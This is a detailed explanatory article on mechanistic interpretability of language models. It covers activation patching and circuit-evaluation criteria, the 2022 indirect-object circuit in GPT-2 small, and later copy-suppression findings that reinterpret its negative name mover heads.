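# Circuit claims about language models that later work revised or contradicted

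## What does a circuit claim say, and how can it turn out wrong?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs. Training produces that computation by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text well. Because no engineer wrote it, researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. In a circuit claim, they name a subset of the network's components and connections (the circuit), claim that it produces some behaviour, and usually say what each part does.

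Later researchers have retested several well-known circuit claims. One describes how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks out the indirect object of a sentence. Another is the standard account of "induction heads", components that continue a repeated sequence. The most recent are case studies that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025 on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The retests affect these claims in different ways, and understanding the differences takes some knowledge of the models and experiments.

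### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100,000 sentences of this type and found that it scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes its position. From then on, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. An early layer can affect a much later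 one through the stream, which does no processing itself.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the final "to", the head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and it computes a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including that one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head sums the values according to these weights, transforms the sum and writes the result into the stream at "to". The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves. A head whose query at "to" matches the key at "Mary", and whose values carry the identity of a name, would move "Mary" to the position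 where the model predicts the next token. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 (or 10.7) is head 7 in layer 10.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It cannot bring in information from other positions, but it can transform what is already there, for instance by combining two pieces of information into a third. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had much less success understanding them.

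After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "to" into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure for the Mary-and-John task is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. For GPT-2 small it averages 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to probability. Components add to the residual stream, so they also add to the logit difference in roughly fixed amounts, whereas two extra points on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that favour names in general. One flaw is that a drop in the wrong name's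 logit raises the difference even if the experiment has merely damaged the model.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it and observing the model's output. In an ablation, they replace the component's output with something uninformative, but they disagree about what to use. The simplest choice is zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the average size of the output, which makes zero an arbitrary replacement. Mean ablation uses an average over a set of reference sentences. This removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name an attention head is carrying, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is carrying a name. The choice of reference sentences therefore matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names because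 an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Resampling ablation uses the component's actual output on another input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing the argument that zeros and averages both push a model into internal states that no real text would produce.

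Activation patching generalises this. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the right answer to the original prompt is "Mary", and the second prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that its right answer is "John". If copying a head's output from the original run into the second makes the model answer "Mary", that output was sufficient to restore the original behaviour. If copying the head's output from the second run into the original makes the model stop answering "Mary", the head's original output was necessary to maintain that behaviour.

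Restoring activations and corrupting them can give different answers about the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component that needs input from both A and B. Restoring only one of them has no effect because the other is still wrong, so an experimenter who restores them one at a time will miss both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, which reveals that both matter. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A changes nothing while B is intact, and a careless reader may conclude that A is idle. This kind of redundancy is common in language models. When later components make up for one that an experimenter has removed, researchers call it self-repair.

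An ordinary patch to a component affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to a chosen connection, which lets researchers distinguish a head that contributes to the answer directly from one that acts by changing where another head attends. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique from single connections to whole hypotheses. The researcher lists every path that matters under the hypothesis, runs all the other paths on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Causal scrubbing, a related but stricter method, resamples every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

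All of these methods detect only what differs between the inputs. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people but misses whatever makes the answer a country, because that is the same in both. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts used to produce it.

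### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for checking a candidate circuit as a whole. One is faithfulness, which requires the circuit by itself to do about as well as the full model. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, then the circuit is faithful when |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

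A hypothetical model shows why faithfulness is not enough. Head A passes information to head B, which increases the logit difference in favour of the correct name. Heads D and E do the same job in parallel. The logit difference is 4.0 when both pairs work, 3.8 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. Researchers find A and B, ablate everything else, and measure 3.8, so their circuit recovers 95% of the behaviour. But if they remove B from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0, because A has no effect without B, while the full model's is still 3.8 because D and E still work.

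Completeness requires that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| be small for every set K of components in the circuit, where ∖ means "without". In the invented case, K is B and the difference is 3.8. Completeness is hard to test fully because a circuit of 20 components has more than a million such subsets. Researchers test only a sample, so a circuit that passes may still fail on a set nobody tried.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other components such that removing v after K changes the score substantially. In the full circuit of A, B, D and E, removing B lowers the score by only 0.2, but removing it after D lowers the score by 3.8, so B belongs in the circuit. A fifth head would not belong if removing it never changed the score.

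Averaging can make a circuit look better than it is on any of these tests. If the circuit scores higher than the model on half the sentences and lower on the rest, F(C) may equal F(M) even though the two disagree on every sentence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore take the difference on each input before averaging. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem. Some heads push the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that omits all of them and half of the helpful heads can seem to recover the full performance.

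### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and even single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look instead for sparse features, which are directions in the model's activations. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often match something a person can name. A transcoder uses such features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one point (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built a replacement model by swapping a model's MLP layers for a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest replacement model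 for an 18-layer test model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms for the transcoder's errors and hold the attention weights at their original values, which makes the outputs match the original model's exactly. The resulting attribution graph has tokens, active features, correction terms and output logits as its nodes, and its edges give the direct effect of one node on another. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph traces paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. The original model could also produce the same output through a different mechanism,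 so Ameisen and colleagues push features up or down in that model (a form of steering) to see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report general qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

### Five verdicts on a claim

A circuit claim is about which components of a particular model matter for a particular behaviour, and later experiments may contradict any part of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by a specific dataset, and warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset does not in general carry over to another. They also stress that where the important components are is a separate question from what they compute. Authors or readers may also take the claim further than the evidence supports. Sharkey and colleagues regret how often people in the field have mistaken hypotheses about components for conclusions.

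The mildest verdict is that a claim was incomplete, meaning that the named components do what the researchers thought but others also contribute. Evidence of incompleteness must come from the same model and the same kind of prompt as the original claim. A critic must show either that a missing component changes the behaviour, or that removing some set of components makes the circuit and the model behave differently, as in the invented case above.

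A retest can also confirm that a component affects the behaviour but show that the published description of its role is inaccurate. To show this, a critic needs an experiment for which the old and new descriptions predict different results; a new description that merely fits the same data is not enough. Descriptions are less reliable when they are based on a narrow selection of text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same internal direction, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

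A circuit claim can also hold for a narrower range of inputs than the original paper implied. Researchers show this by keeping the model fixed, varying the prompts, and finding that the circuit no longer reproduces the model's behaviour. They must first check that the full model still performs the task on the new prompts, because otherwise there is nothing for the circuit to reproduce. This outcome looks common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits across 136 pairs of variants of the same task, including variants of the Mary-and-John task. In 86 pairs, the circuit for one variant worked on the other, but not vice versa. Such a result does not count against a claim that was limited to one template, so whether a claim was wrong depends on what the original paper said as well as on what the model does.

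The most serious finding against a circuit claim is that it was wrong about the model it described. Showing this requires testing the same model on inputs within the claim's stated scope and getting a result the claim rules out. Suppose researchers say that a certain head supplies the name "Mary". Someone then replaces the head's output with its output for "Alice", but the model still prefers "Mary" by the same margin, and no other head compensates. This experiment alone would leave room for doubt, since the intervention may have put the model in an unnatural state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. It seems fair to hold a refutation to a comparable standard.

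In the remaining cases, other researchers search competently for the same mechanism in a different model and don't find it. The original claim may still be correct. The two models have different parameters, and often different designs and training data, so the second may solve the task in another way. The search may also have missed a mechanism that is there, particularly if it relied on a newly trained transcoder, which will fail to capture some of what the model computes. A null result can't distinguish these possibilities from an error in the first study, but it does count against any suggestion that the mechanism is general.

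In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token emerged at about the same stage of training, around 1,000 steps in, but their location in the network was much less consistent. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so L10H7 in one model need not resemble L10H7 in another. Trott suggests asking instead whether some component performs the same function, appears at the same stage of training, or has the same relation to other components. Two models may match on one of these criteria and differ on the others.

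The answer can also depend on how circuits are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They listed the ten top-scoring heads for each version, and the lists for a dense version and one with 75% of its weights at zero overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared connections between components instead, the overlap was low from the start.

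A null result in another model therefore supports only the verdict "not reproduced elsewhere". The other four verdicts require experiments on the original model. Anyone can run those experiments on GPT-2 small because its weights are public. Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so even a thorough search that finds nothing in an open model can't settle whether Anthropic's claims about Haiku are correct.

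## What did the 2022 indirect-object circuit claim, and what did its authors leave open?

Wang and colleagues set out to explain, from prompt to prediction, how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They call Mary the indirect object and John the subject. They label the first "John" S1, the second S2, and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, END.

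The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to [A]". They also used each template with the first two names swapped, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the name in the same slot. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each is a single token, which keeps positions aligned when the researchers average activations over many sentences. They counted the model as performing the task if it gave [A] a higher probability than [B], even if it gave some other word a higher probability than both. On average, the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.49.

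### The proposed algorithm

The algorithm they propose is short: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They attribute it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. (In a conference abstract for the same paper, Wang and colleagues give the number as 28.)

The circuit detects the repeated name at S2, where duplicate-token heads attend back to S1, the earlier "John". A second route uses two heads in sequence. A previous-token head at "went", the word after S1, records that the preceding word was "John". An induction head at S2 then matches that record and attends to "went". Both routes add information about where the first "John" was to the residual stream at S2.

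S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence. They attend from END to S2 and write the information into the residual stream at "to", where the name-mover heads compute their queries. This makes the name movers attend less to S1, so most of their attention goes to "Mary". The name movers then copy the name they attend to into the output, which raises its logit.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, and backup name movers, which matter mainly when the ordinary name movers are missing.

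| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 → S1 | Writes the position of S1 into the stream at S2 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after S1 → S1 | Records which word came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 → word after S1 | Writes the position of S1 into the stream at S2 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | Turns the name movers away from S1 |
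| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → indirect object | Raises the right name's logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → earlier names | Lowers the right name's logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → varies | Contributes more when the name movers are ablated |

### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backward from the logits. They used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the answer, replacing the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They held every other head at its original output so that the change could not travel through another head. They let the MLP layers recompute, so an effect that passed through an MLP still counted as direct. They then averaged the effect on the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

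The three name movers were identified because patching them lowered the logit difference. A companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, describes name movers as a class of heads whose role its authors understand fairly robustly. The heads' weights copy names, and the more a head attends to a name, the more strongly it writes that name into the residual stream.

To learn why the name movers attend to "Mary", Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads stood out, the S-inhibition heads, and patching them together shifted the name movers' attention towards S1. These heads might be passing on which name is repeated, or where it first occurred. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" separates the two possibilities, because John is still the repeated name but first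 appears in a different position. When the researchers patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences altered in this way, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit on average. Outputs from sentences with unrelated names in the original positions reduced it only to 2.45.

Both kinds of information matter, then, but position matters more. The researchers fitted the results with a simple formula:

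logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" works the same way, with 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. "Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that the position signal mostly encodes the distance between S1 and S2, because lengthening the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference, but it acknowledges that the evidence for this is slight.

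The S-inhibition heads don't attend to S1, so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values identified heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. Replacing these four heads' outputs with those from sentences where the position was changed caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. This is good evidence that the four heads pass on the position, since heads that passed on the name itself should have given a different result.

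The authors traced the circuit back one more step, through the induction heads' keys, to the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. They found heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 in a separate search, through the S-inhibition heads' keys. These three heads have more diffuse attention, and the authors call them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the early heads on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, the usual sign of an induction head. The fuzzy duplicate-token head, 0.10, failed the corresponding test for duplicate-token heads. On ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to the earlier occurrence when the current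 token is a repeated name.

In this circuit, the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to an earlier position. On the standard account, induction heads copy the token they attend to, so they would predict "went" after the second "John". Wang and colleagues noted this mismatch but did not investigate how the heads produce the pointer.

### Who found the negative and backup heads

The first path-patching experiment also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that directly reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Removing one of them from the circuit gives a logit difference of 3.13 or 3.27, depending on which is removed. Removing both gives 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Because these heads also make the correct next token less likely on repeated random sequences, "Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that they may do something more general than this task requires.

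Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for missing components. They ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, the negative heads had become less negative, head 10.7 had even begun to help, and several previously minor heads had become the main contributors. They counted as backups the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

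*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) summarises backup name movers as heads that do the name movers' job when those are ablated. In the 2022 paper, only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively. The label therefore fits about half the class well. The 2022 paper says that these differences were not studied thoroughly, and it leaves open what causes the compensation and how it works.

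Wang and colleagues (2022) discovered both the negative name movers and self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) gave a much fuller account of what head 10.7 does on ordinary text, but they credit Wang and colleagues with the negative name movers and call the indirect-object task the first known example of self-repair.

Some retellings are even less accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that attributes the circuit to Anthropic, although it was found at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same answer also describes S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit directly, whereas in the original account they act by redirecting the name movers' attention.

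### The circuit on its own tests

The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the behaviour.

The completeness results were mixed. The circuit and the model differed little when the researchers removed ten random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time. The researchers then searched for sets that would widen the gap, adding one head at a time. With the worst set removed, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The sets found this way mix several classes (one contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head), and the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit lacks. The original paper therefore contained direct evidence that the circuit is incomplete on the model and prompts it studied.

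The faithfulness score looks less impressive when compared with that of a simpler circuit. Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative, backup and fuzzy ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, presumably in part because it excluded heads that work against the right answer. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, which supports the larger one. But the targeted search found similarly large differences from the full model for both circuits.

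All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but some passed only narrowly. The smallest effects were about 1% of the model's logit difference, with the score changing from 0.45 to 0.41 for heads 9.0 and 11.9. The test counts changes in either direction, so name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11. The intact circuit's score is also unclear, because the minimality table appears to give 2.62 while the faithfulness result implies 3.10.

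All these figures depend on MLP layers that the circuit does not explain. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the model's preference between the names. Each of the other MLP layers seems to matter little, but ablating all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The paper uses the 26 heads to explain how information moves between positions and treats the processing in between as a black box.

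Wang and colleagues also used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model picks out the right name because it occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. Between the two halves of each prompt they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence instead repeated the subject, the name that already occurred twice, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the errors. This supports the claim that the model uses duplication. But the algorithm can't fully explain the model's behavior on prompts where both names are repeated, because discarding every repeated name would leave nothing to output, and the model still preferred the right name about three times in four. Wang and colleagues did not claim to understand the mechanism there,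 and conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Limits the authors stated

When the paper came out, Wang and colleagues did not know why S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLP layers and layer normalisation (a step that rescales a component's input) contribute. For lack of time, they had not checked in the weights whether duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions, and they had skipped a similar analysis of the induction heads. The circuit identifies which heads matter and roughly what they pass on, but the paper does not derive this from the model's parameters.

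They were also cautious about extending the claim to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, they again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but some of those heads attended to neither name, which suggested something more complicated than name movers.

The researchers are franker in the companion post, where they call their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they picked a well-defined behaviour that they expected to be able to explain. They doubt that it represents what language models usually do. They also describe a mistake in an earlier version of the work, in which they ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the task's own sentences. Those averages still carried the information that a name was repeated, so the duplicate-token and induction heads looked almost irrelevant.

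In the comments under the post, a co-author reports that about half the logit difference remained in a later causal-scrubbing test. Conmy, another co-author, later used the circuit as a reference for checking the results of automated search methods. Conmy and colleagues warn that such hand-made references probably include unneeded connections and miss more important ones.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also suggests that the model probably uses a slightly different circuit for each template, and that the reported circuit is probably the one most active across the dataset. The logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40% across sentences, which the authors could not explain, and nearly all their results are averages over the whole dataset.

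## Why do some attention heads push against the right answer?

Wang and colleagues could not explain why a trained model would contain the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. To check that these are name movers with the sign reversed, they passed names through each head's value and output matrices and flipped the sign of the result. The name was then among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that the heads help the model hedge. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. A head that reduces the model's confidence may therefore lower the average loss, even though it raises the loss whenever the model is right.

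A year later, McDougall and colleagues gave a more general description, mainly of head 10.7. On their account, if earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. They call this copy suppression and say it isn't specific to names or indirect objects.

### "All's fair in love and war"

When GPT-2 small is given the prompt "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers favour "love", which already appears in the sentence, as the next word. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" therefore points partly towards "love". L10H7 computes its query from that stream, and the query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its value and output weights then produce a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the leading prediction. Without L10H7, the model completes the phrase as "love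 and love", as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper.

Similar cases occur in ordinary web text. After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the head lowers the logit for "cocaine", and the actual next word is "alcohol". Words that have appeared once in a text are more likely to appear again, so it makes sense for early layers to raise their logits. The head corrects some of the cases where early layers raise them too much.

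The same steps explain the result on the Mary-and-John task. The name movers in layer 9 copy "Mary" into the stream at "to", and L10H7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. The copied word is right in this sentence and every other sentence of the 2022 dataset, because the correct answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence. A head that suppresses copied words will therefore push against the right answer throughout that dataset, whatever it does on other text.

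McDougall and colleagues tested whether the negative heads really follow the name movers. They replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing unrelated names. If the negative heads could pick out the indirect object by themselves, they should still have attended to "Mary" more than to the first "John". Instead the gap between the two attention weights shrank to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. (Because these heads have less to suppress when the name movers are gone, copy suppression also accounts for 39% of the self-repair measured on this task.)

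### Evidence from the weights and from web text

A head's value and output weights combine into an output-value (OV) matrix, and its query and key weights into a query-key (QK) matrix. McDougall and colleagues expanded L10H7's OV matrix so that it had a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

From right to left in the product, W_E turns a token into its starting vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's own matrix, and W_U converts the result into logits. The product includes MLP₀ because later parts of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens from its output more than from the starting vector. Each column of the product lists how every logit changes if the head attends only to that column's token. The diagonal entry is the token's effect on its own logit.

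For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". The paper summarises this as the head suppressing 84.70% of the tokens it attends to, but that is loose, because the calculation counts each vocabulary entry once and involves no text. A separate test on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, comes closer to measuring how often the head suppresses the tokens it attends to. When the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

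The corresponding product for attention is W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E). Each row stands for a token the model might be predicting, and each column for a token that might be in the context. W_U is on the query side because it contains each token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit. In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry was the largest. For example, if the query came purely from a prediction of "love", the head would attend to "love" more than to any other token.

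The diagonal pattern in this figure suggests that the head responds to predictions. A head that simply attends to tokens resembling the current one, as a duplicate-token head does, could also produce this pattern, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. To test this, the researchers put the current token's representation on the query side in place of the prediction. The diagonal pattern became much weaker, which supports the first explanation.

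They also looked at the predictions where the head matters most. They took the 5% of OpenWebText predictions on which ablating L10H7 did the most damage (these account for half of the head's total benefit) and examined a sample. In 80% of the sample, three conditions held together:

- before L10H7, a token from the context was among the model's ten leading predictions;
- that token was one of the two to which the head attended most;
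- it was also one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

The researchers used the "logit lens" to find the model's leading predictions partway through its layers. This method applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream, skipping the later layers. The 80% figure describes cases selected for their large effect, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's everyday activity is copy suppression.

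### Removing everything except copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's contribution is copy suppression by ablating everything else the head does. If the model's predictions barely change, copy suppression must account for most of that contribution.

The method treats each term of the head's output separately. At position D, that output is

output(D) = Σ a(D,S) · r(S)

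where S runs over the positions the head can read from, a(D,S) is the attention weight, and r(S) is the vector that the head would write if it attended only to S. The ablation then works as follows:

1. At each position D, use the logit lens to find how strongly the model already predicts each token in the context. Keep the contributions from the 5% of source tokens with the highest predicted probability, and replace the rest with averages.
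2. Project each remaining contribution onto the unembedding vector of its own source token. This discards whatever the head wrote in other directions.
3. Keep the projected contribution only if it is negative, so that it lowers the token's logit.

In the "love and war" example, D is "and". The first step keeps the contribution from "love" because the model strongly predicts that word there. It replaces the contributions from words the model does not predict with averages. The other two steps keep only the part of the contribution from "love" that lowers the prediction of "love".

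The researchers measured the damage with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the ablated model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText for the specialised ablation (D_CSPA) and for an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the logits (D_MA). The share of the effect explained is

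1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

and for L10H7 it came to 76.9%. The specialised ablation therefore disturbed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether. Effects that pass through later layers are outside this measure, but they seem to be minor. Ablating the direct path raised the model's loss by about 0.010, compared with 0.0016 for all the indirect paths.

When the researchers applied only the first step, which filters where the head reads from, they retained 95.2% of the effect. When they applied only the projection and the sign filter, which simplify what the head writes, they retained 81.1%, so this simplification loses more. Copy suppression explained more of the effect where the head mattered more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most.

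L10H7's score of 76.9% is less distinctive than it seems, because the same ablation also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although none scored as high. The score also depends on the measure used. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were improbable to begin with, even if one of them turns out to be the actual next word. When the researchers measured the net change in loss instead, copy suppression explained 82%. When they used the size of the change on each prediction, regardless of direction, it explained 45%.

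### One head, several labels

A group at Anthropic had already reported heads of this kind in 2022, describing them as doing the reverse of induction. Given "Barack Obama ... Barack", an induction head makes "Obama" a more likely prediction, while one of these heads attends to the earlier "Obama" and makes it less likely. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. If copy suppression is the underlying mechanism, such a head wouldn't need to recognise repeated sequences itself. It would suppress "Obama" because an induction head has predicted the word and it already appears in the context.

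To test the connection, they scored heads from several families of models on how much each head lowered the correct token in two tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on each. The correlation doesn't show that all these heads work the same way, but for L10H7 there is also the evidence from its weights.

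*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found the same two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, while studying how models retrieve facts about countries. Removing the country's identity from the heads' outputs showed that they had mainly been lowering the probability of the country's name. They had little direct effect on the other token the study tracked. This fits copy suppression quite well, since the country's name was already in the prompt.

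"Negative name mover" accurately describes what L10H7 does on the 2022 dataset, but it is misleading as a general label for the head. The later work confirms that the head matters and that it lowers the right name's logit. It gives a different explanation of why the head attends to that name, and this explanation also covers words that are not names. This is a fairly mild case of mislabelling, since the original paper was cautious. The evidence for L11H10 is thinner. McDougall and colleagues apply the 76.9% figure to both heads in their post, but the paper reports it only for L10H7.

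### What copy suppression leaves unexplained

Some of the missing 23.1% probably reflects the head suppressing tokens related to the attended token as well as the attended token itself. In 42% of the OpenWebText cases with substantial attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it. For instance, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison" most, or attended to "keley", the second half of "Berkeley", and suppressed the whole word most. Projecting onto a single token's vector captures this broader suppression only partly. McDougall and colleagues suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better name.

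A more serious gap is that the specialised ablation does not show why the head attends to predicted tokens. It restricts which tokens the head can read from but keeps the original attention weights on those tokens, so the head could be attending to them for some reason other than the model's prediction. To test the cause, the researchers recomputed each attention score using only the part of the residual stream that lies along the candidate token's unembedding vector. This preserved just 25% of the effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted a separate scale and offset for each token.

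Something else in the query also matters, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents, though it seems to be tied to the prediction. On the Mary-and-John task, it comes from the same name movers that write "Mary" into the residual stream, and in their output it is slightly more important than the "Mary" direction itself. In most of the worst failures on web text, L10H7 was attending mainly to a capitalised word, which looks more like copy suppression that the test missed than a separate function. In their post, McDougall and colleagues say they had long believed the unembedding vector was the main input to the query, because all their experiments until then had been consistent with that.

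They also can't predict exactly when suppression will switch on or how strong it will be. The head made the model's prediction worse almost as often as it made it better, although its average effect was beneficial. Most heads in the last three layers also do direct harm on more than a quarter of predictions.

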